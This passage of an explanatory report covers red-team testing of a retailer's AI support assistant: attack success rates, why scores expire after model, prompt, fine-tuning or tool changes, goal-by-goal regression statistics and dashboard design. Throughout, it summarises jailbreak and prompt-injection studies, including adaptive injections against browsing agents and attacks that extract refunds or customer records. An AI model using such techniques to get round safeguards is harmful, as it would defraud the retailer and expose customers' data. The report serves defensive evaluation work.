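Even one leak of customer data may be too many. If the same 1,000 people tried to extract another customer's records and each had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. To keep that chance below 10%, the success rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000, and demonstrating this would take about 28,000 independent goals with no breaks. The retailer tested 50 goals, and three of them broke. It would do better to change the assistant's permissions so that it can open only the signed-in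 customer's records.

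## When a score expires and how to re-run the test

Every bound calculated from a test describes the assistant as it was on the day of the test. The retailer will edit the system prompt, add help pages and move to a newer model, and attackers will find new tricks even if the retailer changes nothing. A score applies to one configuration, attack set, judge and date, and if any of these changes, the next score measures something different.

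The judge and the attack set are easy to forget because neither is part of the product. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks written in languages with little training data, and the average ASR was 96.0% with a judge that searched for keywords and 2.7% with a judge built on Qwen3. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) gave one attacking program three different sets of instructions. After three rounds against the same small model, the ASR was 53% with one set and 69% with the best, and each set succeeded on some prompts where the others failed.

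### Changes to the model

A new model can be less secure than the one it replaces. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. One attack searched for a working prompt by trial and error, and the other rephrased the request once in a persuasive way. Together they succeeded in 5.76% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The persuasive attack's success rate rose from 0.42% against Fable 5 to 7.63% against Fable 5.1. But for requests that endanger children, the search attack's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5% between the same two models.

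The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size, because Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also replied to 76% of the attacks, compared with 56% for Fable 5, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Among attempts that got a reply, the search attack succeeded about equally often against both models (12.1% and 9.7%), but the persuasive attack still succeeded far more often against the newer model (9.5% compared with 0.7%).

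Other model families show the same uneven progress. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), the ASR was 19.0% for Google's Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4, though each model had only three runs. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The misconduct rate fell in five families and rose in four.

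The Gemma study also found that attacks that had worked on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. An operator who replays the attacks that broke the old model may therefore get an excellent result on the new one even if it is no more secure. A more capable model can also be vulnerable to attacks that its predecessor couldn't understand. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that a model that can't decode a disguised request will answer harmlessly for reasons unrelated to safety. Once a successor can decode the request, the attack works unless safety training covers that disguise.

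An operator may not know that a hosted model has changed. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found both improvements and declines across seven types of task. F5 (2026) warns that a model scoring about 93 on its security index can score 73 to 77 a couple of months later, even if the customer's code hasn't changed. F5 attributes the drop to a change in the underlying model, but the index's attacks have also changed over time, and F5 doesn't separate the two causes.

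Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a company's own examples, can do much more damage. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) recounts that in 2023, Qi and colleagues pushed the ASR above 90% with as few as ten harmful examples. They also found that harmless examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat more willing to give harmful answers. An honest company is more likely to face the second problem.

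In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless sets of questions and answers, five times each. They sent 440 unsafe requests to every fine-tuned model, and the share fulfilled rose substantially in every case. In the most variable case, the share ranged from 73% to 82% across runs that differed only by chance. A company that repeats its fine-tuning with the same data and settings therefore still needs a new test. The new content seems to matter more than the fine-tuning process, because safety declined much less in a model trained on its own answers to the same questions.

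Fine-tuning on a small amount of data can be enough to make a score out of date. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.1 that was trained to refuse harmful requests until its attack success rate (ASR) was 0%. The ASR rose to 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples and was 67.9% after 5,000. The researchers had done the safety training themselves, so a commercial model might hold up better, but a developer can't assume that a brief fine-tuning run is a minor change.

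Quantisation stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared the usual 16-bit version of Qwen3-4B with three quantised versions. The 16-bit version fulfilled 14.7% of unsafe requests, and the quantised versions fulfilled 11.0%, 13.3% and 19.0%. With 300 requests, differences of this size could be due to chance. On a test of whether the model would deceive, the rate rose more clearly, from 42.7% in the 16-bit version to 53.7% in the most affected quantised version, which used 4-bit numbers.

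Compression can also break a model in a way that makes the judge's score misleading. When Agnihotri and colleagues compressed the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits, the share of unsafe requests it apparently fulfilled rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, but 42% of its responses were repetitive nonsense. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports a case where breaking the model lowered the unsafe rate instead. Gemma 7B's rate was 6.9% before compression, and four compression methods changed it by less than one percentage point. A fifth, SmoothQuant, made 99.8% of the model's answers invalid and none unsafe, so a score that counted only unsafe answers would have been perfect.

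### Changes around the model

A harmless edit to the system prompt can change the result as much as a new model. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the model and the text of each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, using prompts that were not about safety. One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 2% of requests under the default prompt and on 58% under a prompt that gave the model a conscientious personality. The success rate of a different attack on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2% under another personality.

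Park and colleagues also tried 15 ordinary role prompts from a public collection on a model whose default ASR was 14%. "Performance Engineer" lowered it by 10 percentage points and "Philosophy Tutor" raised it by 50. Even rewording a prompt can change the ASR. A prompt describing an agreeable personality gave 6%, while ten paraphrases of it averaged 18%. These are older models, and each rate comes from only 50 requests, so the effect on a current assistant could be much smaller.

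Without a jailbreak, every harmful request in the main experiments failed under every system prompt. A developer who re-tested with plain requests after each edit would have seen a 0% success rate every time and missed all these differences.

Tools can also make a model refuse less. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 11 image-processing models tested refused fewer harmful requests when given four tools, for zooming, labelling objects, reading text and running code. The share of harmful requests they failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 14.6% to 16.8%, and for Kimi K2.6 from 30.6% to 41.0%.

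The content of the tools' output doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, the failure rate hardly changed (34.2%, compared with 34.0% for the real tool). Failures became more common as a model made more tool calls, and less common when the researchers repeated the user's request just before the final answer. One explanation is that the harmful request gets lost among the tool results. If so, a new tool could weaken refusals even on tasks where its output is irrelevant.

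Retrieved documents can have a similar effect. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on more than 5,000 harmful questions, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the passages and 9.2% with them. About 82% of the unsafe answers came when all the retrieved passages were safe, because the model put harmless information to a harmful use or added knowledge of its own.

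How often a model gives harmful answers can depend on which documents it sees. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models with three kinds of document. Harmful answers were most common when a document contained the requested information. Documents on the same topic without the answer raised the rate clearly for one model, slightly for another, and not at all for the other three. Unrelated documents gave the safest results. A retailer that adds pages about shoe sizes probably has less to worry about than a chemical supplier that adds handling instructions.

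Developers can't rely on a warning in the system prompt to reverse the drop in refusals that comes with adding retrieval to a model. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), adding safety instructions to agents with retrieval raised their refusal rates only moderately, and most still refused less often than the same models without retrieval.

These studies of tools and documents measured refusals of harmful requests. The retailer's bigger concern is prompt injection, which the studies did not measure. A new tool or source of text, such as the delivery notes mentioned earlier, also opens a route for injection that the old test did not cover.

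There is less evidence on filter changes. Nasr and colleagues, discussed earlier, compared models with and without various defences, and *PandaGuard* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison. But an operator is more likely to update a filter or adjust its threshold than to add or remove one, and published attack success rates before and after such a change are hard to find. The team will need its own measurements of attack success and over-refusal.

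Sampling settings also affect the results. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different verdicts across these 20 runs. Even at temperature 0, which is supposed to make the wording non-random, 5% to 12% did. Some of those differences came from the judge, and Larsen also counted changes from "refused" to "partly answered". So if one verdict changes after an edit, a team can't conclude that the edit caused it.

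### Expiry without any change

A score also goes out of date even if the system stays the same, because attacks improve. The testing firm CalypsoAI (2025) reported that security scores on its leaderboard fell in July 2025 after it added a new jailbreak technique called Style Injection, even though known attacks had become much less effective. The June scores hadn't covered this technique, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the models had become less secure.

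garak's developers expect the same thing to happen with their scanner. The documentation for garak warns that none of its scores is stable over time and that this is intentional. The same target will most likely get a worse score from a newer version. Users should compare scores only if they come from the same version and configuration, which the checksum mentioned earlier helps them check.

The gap between static and adaptive attacks, described earlier, is still wide. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed prompt injections and then with a program that could revise each injection, for up to 64 attempts in all. The fixed injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the agent, and the revised ones on 31% to 95%. Against GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 0.5% to 65%. When the goal was to change something in an application, which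 is the closest case to a refund, the revised attacks succeeded 28.5% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 7.9% against Claude Sonnet 5.

A stable score on a fixed set is therefore weak evidence that the assistant can resist this year's attackers.

### What to record

To repeat a test, or to find out why its result changed, the team needs a record of everything that went into it:

- the exact version of the model, including any fine-tuning and quantisation;
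- the system prompt, tool definitions, permissions, filters and filter thresholds;
- the documents available for retrieval;
- the temperature and other sampling settings;
- the attacks, the attacking model, the number of tries and the stopping rule;
- the judge, its instructions and its threshold;
- the date, all transcripts and all verdicts.

For anything stored in a file, the team can also save a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character almost certainly changes the hash. Software can compare hashes before every release to detect changes to the prompt, so nobody has to remember whether it was edited.

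The retailer can't compute a hash for a model on another company's servers. It can ask for a fixed version instead of a name that always points to the latest one, and record any version label the provider returns. It can also send the same few hundred prompts every day and track the overall pattern of responses. Given Larsen's results, some verdicts will change every day by chance, so the alarm should go off only when the total moves well outside its usual range.

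### Which test for which change

The team can't run its most expensive test after every edit, but it can keep a regression set of perhaps 120 goals: all 20 refund goals, all 50 customer-data goals and 50 of the others. Five attempts at each goal makes 600 attempts, about a quarter of the original test. The set should include jailbreaks and injections as well as plain requests, since plain requests alone would have missed every effect that Park and colleagues found.

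| Change | Quick regression set | Full run |
|---|---|---|
| Small edit to the system prompt | Always | If the quick set shows a new serious failure |
| New role or new rules in the system prompt | Always | If they concern refunds or customer data |
| New model version, fine-tuning or quantisation | First, to find obvious faults cheaply | Always |
| New tool or wider permissions | First | Always, with new goals for the tool |
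| Staff edits to help pages | Once for each batch of edits | If the pages cover a new and sensitive subject |
| New source of outside text | First | Always, with injections through that source |
| New filter, threshold or sampling setting | Always, with legitimate requests too | If either rate shifts |
| New judge | Not needed; run the new judge on the old transcripts | Not needed |
| New attack technique in circulation | Add the technique and run it alone | If it works |

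A full run uses both old and new attacks, with the strongest attacker the team's resources allow. A full run matters most when the model changes, because attacks on one generation of Gemma rarely worked on the next.

### Old and new attacks

The retailer needs two sets of attacks. It keeps a fixed set unchanged to track the trend, and for each full run it builds a fresh set from new techniques. A score from one set can't be compared directly with a score from the other. Suppose the old assistant scored 94 on the fixed set, and the new one scores 91 on a fresh set of 200 goals. To find out whether security has declined, the team has to run the old assistant on the fresh set too:

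| | Fixed set, 500 goals | Fresh set, 200 goals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old assistant | 94.0 | 88.0 |
| New assistant | 95.8 | 91.0 |

The new assistant scores higher than the old one on both sets, so the apparent drop from 94 to 91 came from harder attacks. If the team had published only those two figures, managers might have reversed an update that helped.

The comparison is fair only if the attacks weren't tailored to one of the versions. If testers spend a week refining the fresh attacks against the new assistant but don't put the same effort into attacking the old one, the new one will look worse. The team should either give an adaptive attacker the same number of tries against each version separately, or combine the attacks developed against each version and run the full set on both.

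Sometimes the team can't retest the old version because the provider has withdrawn the model. The team can prepare by also testing a reference system that it controls, such as an open-weight model with the retailer's prompt and tools. If the reference system's score drops from 80 to 70 on the fresh set, the fresh attacks are probably harder. This is less reliable than testing the old assistant, because the same attack can be harder for one model to resist than for another. MLCommons similarly grades each system relative to a reference system.

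### Comparing two runs goal by goal

The 95.8 in the table comes from a simple example. Suppose the retailer's developers take the original assistant, which broke on 30 of 500 goals, and edit only its system prompt. The team repeats the same attacks with the same judge, and 21 goals break. The score has risen from 94 to 95.8, but the totals don't show which goals changed:

| | Breaks after the edit | Doesn't break after the edit | Total |
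|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Broke before the edit | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Didn't break before the edit | 5 | 465 | 470 |
| Total | 21 | 479 | 500 |

The edit apparently fixed 14 goals and broke five others. The exact McNemar test asks whether such a split could easily be chance. It ignores the 481 goals with the same result in both runs, because they don't favour either version. If the edit made no difference, each of the 19 goals that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of five or fewer heads in 19 tosses is

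[C(19,0) + C(19,1) + … + C(19,5)] ÷ 2^19 = 16,664 ÷ 524,288 = 0.032

Here C(19,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 19 goals. The team doubles this probability to include equally uneven splits in the other direction, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.06. If the edit had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time.

This is moderate evidence that the edit helped. The team shouldn't treat the 0.05 cut-off that many researchers use as a boundary between a real improvement and none, because *p* would have been 0.03 with four newly broken goals instead of five. Pairing the goals makes better use of the data. A test that treated 30 of 500 and 21 of 500 as results from unrelated goals would have given a *p*-value of about 0.2.

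Someone should read the transcripts of the five new failures whatever the *p*-value is. Suppose the 14 fixed goals were the eight off-policy answers and the six system-prompt disclosures, and all five new failures are unauthorised refunds. The assistant now fails on 13 of the 20 refund goals, up from eight. Its severity-weighted score, using the earlier weights, falls from 88.9 to 86.6, while its plain score rises from 94 to 95.8.

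The new failures may not be new weaknesses. If each attempt at a goal has a 20% chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 67% of the time. Two identical tests of the same assistant will give different results for that goal 44% of the time. To check whether the edit caused the failures, the team can attack each of the five goals another 50 times on each version. If the attacks on a goal succeed 20 times after the edit and never before it, the edit almost certainly caused the problem. If they succeed about ten times on each version, the weakness was there all along and the first test missed it. The developers have to fix the weakness in either case, but undoing the edit would help only if the edit caused it.

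The team has to repeat all 500 goals, not only the 30 that broke. If each of those 30 had a 20% chance of breaking per attempt, about ten would not break in five new attempts, even if nothing had been repaired. A team that re-tested only those 30 would report about ten fixes that never happened, and could not find new failures among the other 470.

The McNemar test is also poor at detecting small regressions. If an edit breaks five goals and fixes none, *p* is still 0.06, and a sixth broken goal is needed to bring it below 0.05. The quick set therefore needs a simpler rule, such as blocking a release after any new refund or customer-data failure that the team can reproduce.

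### How often to test

Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests testing high-risk agents every quarter and others every six months. It recommends extra tests after significant changes, such as a model upgrade or a new tool connection. Each regular test should include the original attacks and any that have appeared since the last test. Microsoft calls these intervals a reasonable starting point but gives no data for them. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for regular evaluation but lets each organisation decide how often to review its risks.

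Some companies test more often. ASAPP, which supplies AI systems for customer service, tracks the attack success rate for every model update, according to Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems*. Its automated tests cover more than 50 types of vulnerability. F5 reports that some of its customers' release processes include re-testing when a new model version ships or enough time has passed. F5 and Microsoft sell tools for repeated testing, but the measured effects of model and prompt changes support their advice to re-test after a change.

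The right interval depends on how much an undetected fault costs and how much each run costs. Suppose one change a year introduces a fault that costs the retailer $2,000 a week, and a full run always finds it. With quarterly runs, the fault lasts six and a half weeks on average and costs $13,000. With monthly runs, it lasts a little over two weeks and costs about $4,300. The eight extra runs save about $8,700 a year, so they are worthwhile only if each costs less than about $1,100. An automated run could well cost less than that, but a week's work by several experts would cost far more.

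Testing after each change is usually a better use of money than scheduling full runs more often. The automated scan by Erez and colleagues cost about $20 with the better judge. At a similar price, the retailer could test 100 changes a year for about $2,000 and catch many faults before they reached customers. Scheduled full runs are still necessary to catch what these tests can't, such as new attack techniques and unannounced changes by the model's provider.

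For the retailer, a sensible plan would be to run the quick set before every release and the full test after any change that requires it, as well as every quarter even if nothing has changed. As long as the assistant can issue refunds without approval, the team should also try new public attacks on the refund tool as they appear, because a fraudster could use them before the next quarterly test.

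## What the tile should show and what decisions it can support

The retailer can run the right tests at the right times and still make a bad decision, because the operator and the board look only at the tile. A badly designed tile can make a missing, broken or outdated test look like a good result.

### How a tile creates false assurance

The most obvious fault is showing a test that never ran in the same colour as one that passed. GitHub, where programmers store and review code, lets a team require automatic checks before anyone merges a change into the main version. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports "Success" and doesn't stop the merge, even if the check is required. CircleCI, a company that runs such checks, planned to do the same but postponed the change after feedback from users, according to its *Skipped Status Will Now Return Success* (2025). It then decided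 not to report skipped jobs at all, so that required checks must run and pass, according to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*. If the retailer's software skipped the refund test one night because a server was down, a tile that followed GitHub's rule would still be green.

Errors cause similar confusion. Dreadnode shows errors in grey and resisted attacks in green, but its attack success rate treats them the same. When a reviewer reclassifies a successful attack as an error, the software gives it the lowest severity, which doesn't count as a success, so the rate falls just as it would if the model had refused. Labels can also be ambiguous. On Mend's dashboard, described in *Red Teaming Dashboards*, a "failed" test is one in which an attack worked, while a "failed" campaign is presumably one that the software couldn't complete.

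Readers may also take "evaluated" to mean "secure". *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 21 volunteers explored a public dashboard that grades AI models on severe risks, and then rated 13 statements about it. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. Twelve agreed that one aggregate score isn't enough to call an organisation safe. The sample was small. The real gap in understanding could be wider, because the volunteers rated themselves and people who misread a score usually don't know it.

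Colour strongly influences how people read a rating. In *SAFER* (2020), a study of a tool that rates the risk of internet-connected devices, most participants said the colour conveyed the most important information. They still worried about a security camera that the tool rated low-risk, because they were thinking about privacy while the rating covered the camera's built-in software. Most directors have no similar intuition about prompt injection, so they may be less likely to question a green tile. That conclusion is an inference, as there seems to be no study of how directors read red-team results.

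A rounded score doesn't show how much testing it is based on. The retailer's assistant passes 94% of all goals and 94% of customer-data goals, but the second figure is far less certain because it comes from a tenth as many goals. A tile that rounds to whole numbers would also show 100 for an assistant with two broken goals in 500.

Hospital boards have the same problem with their dashboards. *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures* examined 1,488 charts from the board papers of 30 English hospital trusts and found that only 88 showed the role of chance. *An analysis of the structure and content of dashboards* looked at ten patient-safety dashboards. Nine used colour coding, but only two fully defined their measures. In *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian hospitals, an interviewee described the board being alarmed by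 a red flag when the change behind it was ordinary random variation. These studies concern hospitals, but a percentage is no easier to interpret when it describes an AI model.

Rewarding a team for green tiles gives it a reason to drop hard tests or repeat a test until it passes. Deleting the 20 refund goals would raise the retailer's score from 94 to 95.4. Repeating a test can help the team even more. Suppose each of the 20 refund goals has a 10% chance of breaking in any run, and the assistant passes if no more than one breaks. It would pass a single run 39% of the time, but a team that could run the test up to five times and keep the best result would pass 92% of the time. How often AI teams do this is unknown. The retailer can prevent it by having the software log every run, count the failures from all runs, and record who removed a goal and why.

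### "Security theater" and its lesson for the tile

Critics argue more broadly that red teaming can reassure people without making them safer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early exercises on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2. Every exercise found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so the researchers did not call red teaming useless. But none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model, and the researchers concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater".

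Later work has extended the criticism and answered it. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that "theatre" describes how AI companies acknowledge a concern and then point to measures already under way. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft, accepts that some scepticism is healthy and argues for attacking whole products, not just models, as real attackers would. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls red teaming a small part of the tools a company needs. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) supports public testing by outsiders but notes that few people have tried it on a large scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still warns that red teams may miss important classes of risk.

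The tile is useful to the retailer only if some result on it could stop the assistant's release. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a team set the threshold of acceptable risk before testing and name who will make the repairs. They also point out that conflicts of interest may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while external teams often lack the power to block one. The retailer could let the operator, who doesn't answer to the developers, switch off automatic refunds whenever the tile is red.

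### The states a tile needs

Computer security already has a standard way to distinguish such results. Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) specify XCCDF, a format for security checklists and their results. Broadcom's *Results Reported by the Scanner* lists five possible results for each checklist rule: pass, fail, error, not checked and unknown. GitHub also treats old check results as out of date. It archives them after 400 days, and a team must rerun any archived required check before merging.

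A red-team tile needs six states:

| State | Colour | When the tile enters it | What moves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not run | Grey | Nobody has tested this system | A full run |
| Incomplete | Grey, with a warning sign | The run stopped early, or too many goals have no valid verdict | Testing the missing goals |
| Failed | Red | A reproduced severe failure is open, or a category's ASR is above its limit | A repair, then a full run |
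| Unproven | Amber | Every ASR is within its limit, but an upper confidence bound isn't | More goals or a repair |
| Passed | Green | Every upper bound is within its limit, no severe failure is open, and over-refusal is acceptable | Expiry or a new finding |
| Expired | Grey, with the date of the old result | The system has changed, or the result is too old | A full run |

The tile should always show the state in words as well as colour, since three of the states are grey and some readers can't tell red from green.

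Red takes priority over every other state. If eight refund attacks succeed and the server then crashes, the tile must show "failed", because those eight attacks succeeded regardless of the missing verdicts. For the same reason, a failed result never turns grey with age. A tile can also turn red without a new run, such as when an outside researcher reports an attack and the team reproduces it. During a run, the tile keeps its previous state and also shows "test in progress".

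These states depend on conditions for each category, not on ranges of the overall score. *SkillTester* (2026), a benchmark of add-on skills for AI agents, uses ranges. Its published rule averages the pass rates of three groups of security checks and gives "Pass" only for 100, "Caution" for 80 or more, and "Risky" below 80. A skill that passed every check in two groups but only 40% in the third would average 80 and get "Caution" rather than "Risky".

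Ranges also make a label depend heavily on the formula used. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) scored the risks of AI agents with two formulas. The two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.73, but the formulas assigned the same label, out of five, in only 46% of cases. *AgentRiskBOM* therefore recommends using the score to decide what to review and to notice changes, and advises against using it as a certificate.

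### The fields beside the score

Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields that evaluators should complete for each category of harm when a test finds no failures. The need is real, since a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models found only one result with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials. But five categories would give the retailer 110 entries, far too many for a tile. Nine fields are enough:

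| Field on the tile | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Configuration tested | Added |
| Date of the test | Added |
| Attack set and version | Kaur's "elicitation procedure" |
| Attempts per goal | Kaur's "trial unit" and "generations per prompt" |
| Counts with an interval | Kaur's sample size, event count and confidence bound |
| Worst category | Kaur's "harm category", reduced to the one with the highest ASR |
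| Open severe findings | Added |
| Over-refusal | Added |
| Expiry condition | Added |

Kaur's template is attached to one evaluation in a safety argument, but a tile stays on the screen while the system changes, so the tile needs to show the date, the configuration and the expiry condition. Over-refusal gets a separate field because combining it with attack success in one formula requires a judgment about how bad a wrong refusal is compared with a missed attack. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) adds that such a formula also requires an assumption about how common unsafe requests are.

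The tile includes the worst category because averages hide weaknesses. Emmerson and colleagues found something similar when they reworded each test item in several ways and placed it in realistic situations. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B both had average safety scores of about 72.4. When only the worst response to each item counted, Gemma scored 50 and Llama 36. Across all 18 models, this scoring method lowered scores by 14 to 37 points.

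The other fields belong in the full report, one click away. The measures of how similar the goals are and the interval adjusted for that similarity are useful to whoever checks the statistics. Statistical power matters when comparing two systems. Estimating how often an attack would break good and bad systems takes separate experiments. Tests with reworded prompts and new kinds of attack produce results too complex for one line.

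Kaur's evidence threshold depends on how unsafe the team thought the system was before testing and how bad a wrong release would be. The tile replaces that threshold with dollar limits, which managers can debate more easily. The tile's headline is Kaur's "claim licensed", the strongest statement the test supports.

Because of these cuts, someone who reads only the tile will treat the goals as independent and may trust the interval too much. The choice of nine fields is also a judgement, and nobody has tested whether they lead to better decisions than a bare score. Kaur points out that relabelling or aggregating a test's results cannot add evidence, so a tile can at best lose less of it than a bare score does.

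### Limits, vetoes and a tool that can't overpay

For most categories, the team can calculate a limit from the cost of one successful attack:

highest acceptable ASR = loss accepted per year ÷ (people who try per year × loss from one success)

With the same 1,000 would-be cheats a year and $40 refunds as before, an accepted loss of $2,000 a year gives a limit of 2,000 ÷ (1,000 × 40) = 5%, which matches the 95% minimum pass rate. The other figures in this table are invented in the same way:

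| Category | Loss from one success | People trying per year | Accepted loss per year | Limit on ASR | Broken goals | 95% upper bound | State |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Harmful content | $100 | 500 | $2,500 | 5% | 5 of 250 | 4.2% | Passed |
| Off-policy answers | $10 | 2,000 | $2,000 | 10% | 8 of 100 | 14.0% | Unproven |
| System-prompt disclosure | $5 | 1,000 | $1,000 | 20% | 6 of 80 | 14.3% | Passed |
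| Unauthorised refunds | $40 | 1,000 | $2,000 | 5% | 8 of 20 | Not needed | Failed |
| Customer-data disclosure | Unacceptable | 1,000 | None | Veto only | 3 of 50 | Not needed | Failed |

An ASR of 7.5% passes for system-prompt disclosure but would fail for refunds, because a leaked prompt does this retailer little harm. A company that keeps passwords in its system prompt would need a far stricter limit, though moving the passwords out of the prompt would be better.

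For refunds and customer data, any reproduced failure also turns the tile red, whatever the averages are. This veto supplements the limit, which covers attacks the team hasn't found. Known attacks need separate treatment because anyone who learns of one can repeat it. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging advice that language models give in industrial settings, has a similar rule that a convincing explanation can't override a failed safety check.

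Reproducing the failure keeps the team from stopping a release over a faulty test. But an attack that works 2% of the time has a 36% chance of never succeeding in 50 repeats, so a failure that doesn't recur isn't necessarily harmless. The tile should stay amber until somebody has read the transcript and checked the payment records. If managers decide to keep the assistant running despite a veto, the tile stays red and shows who accepted the risk and until when, because suppressing the finding would hide that decision.

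Some protection shouldn't depend on the model at all. The retailer can program its payment software to enforce these rules:

- a refund can't exceed what the customer paid, and goes only to the original payment method;
- each order gets at most one automatic refund;
- any refund above $40 needs an employee's approval;
- automatic refunds stop for the day once they reach $400.

A fooled assistant can still request a $5,000 refund, but the payment software will reject it. Developers can check the software's rules by sending it forbidden requests directly. No language model is involved, so clever wording can't change the outcome.

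These rules limit the damage but don't make the assistant secure. A daily cap of $400 still allows losses of $146,000 a year, and on busy days honest customers will have to wait for an employee. At the measured ASR of 40%, the 1,000 would-be cheats would cost the retailer about $16,000 a year, eight times what its managers accept. The operator should therefore keep requiring human approval for every refund, even with all four rules in place.

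### The retailer's new tile

The old tile was green and said 94. The new one is red:

| Failed: refunds 8 of 20 | |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Support assistant, release 12 (link to the full record) |
| Tested | 3 November 2026 |
| Attack set | Retail set, version 1: 500 goals, fixed attacks |
| Attempts per goal | 5 |
| Goals broken | 30 of 500, or 6.0% (95% interval 4.1% to 8.5%); score 94 |
| Worst category | Refunds, 40% (19% to 64%) |
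| Open severe findings | 11: eight refunds, three customer-data leaks |
| Over-refusal | 7 of 200 legitimate requests |
| Expires | At the next change that requires a full run, or on 3 February 2027 |

The tile still shows the 94 in small type so the team can follow the trend on this attack set. The headline gives the reason for the failure, and clicking it should open the eight transcripts.

If the developers repair the refund tool and a retest finds no failures on the 20 refund goals, the tile stays red and its headline changes to "Failed: customer data 3 of 50". Once they also restrict the assistant to the signed-in customer's records and a full run finds no more leaks, the tile turns amber and reads "Unproven: refunds 0 of 20, could be up to 14%". If a test of 59 refund goals finds no failures, the upper bound falls below 5% and refunds pass. Off-policy answers would still need a repair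 or more testing before the tile could turn green.

### What each decision needs

| Decision | Is the score enough? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 40 assistants should we review first? | It suffices, among assistants in the same state | State first, then score |
| Which models should we drop from a long list? | It suffices when the gaps are large and all models took the same test | The score |
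| Which of two finalists should we buy? | It helps | Results by category, inside the buyer's own application |
| Did the last change make things worse? | It helps | Comparison goal by goal |
| Should we make a filter stricter? | It helps | ASR and over-refusal together |
| Can we release this version? | It helps only if there is no veto | The state |
| Can the assistant issue refunds without approval? | Irrelevant | Refund results, open findings and the rules in the payment software |
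| What should we repair first? | Irrelevant | Open findings and the loss from each |
| Did someone attack us last week? | Irrelevant | Logs and payment records |
| Can we tell customers the assistant is secure? | No score is enough | A narrower statement of what the team tested and found |

### When executives want one number

Many executives will reasonably object that they can't read nine fields for every system, since forty assistants would mean 360 entries. The ten patient-safety dashboards mentioned earlier show an average of 28 measures each, and one shows 84, which probably makes it hard to notice the one that matters. The volunteers in the study by Emmerson and colleagues also understood the basic score better than anything else on the dashboard. An executive who gets no number will ask for one, and somebody will hastily make one up.

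The retailer can give executives a number as long as the veto appears beside it. The short version of its tile would read "94, failed: refunds" and link to the findings. The software should export this text as a single label, so that nobody can copy the 94 to a slide without the rest. For a whole company, a count such as "31 passed, 4 failed, 5 expired", with the failed systems named, works better than an average score, because 39 good assistants don't make up for one that gives away money.

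A veto that covers too much can also do harm. In the Australian hospitals, many interviewees complained that unrealistic targets set off red and orange flags, and executives who see red flags every month will probably stop reacting to them. The retailer should therefore limit the veto to unauthorised refunds and customer-data leaks, and record that limit before the next test.
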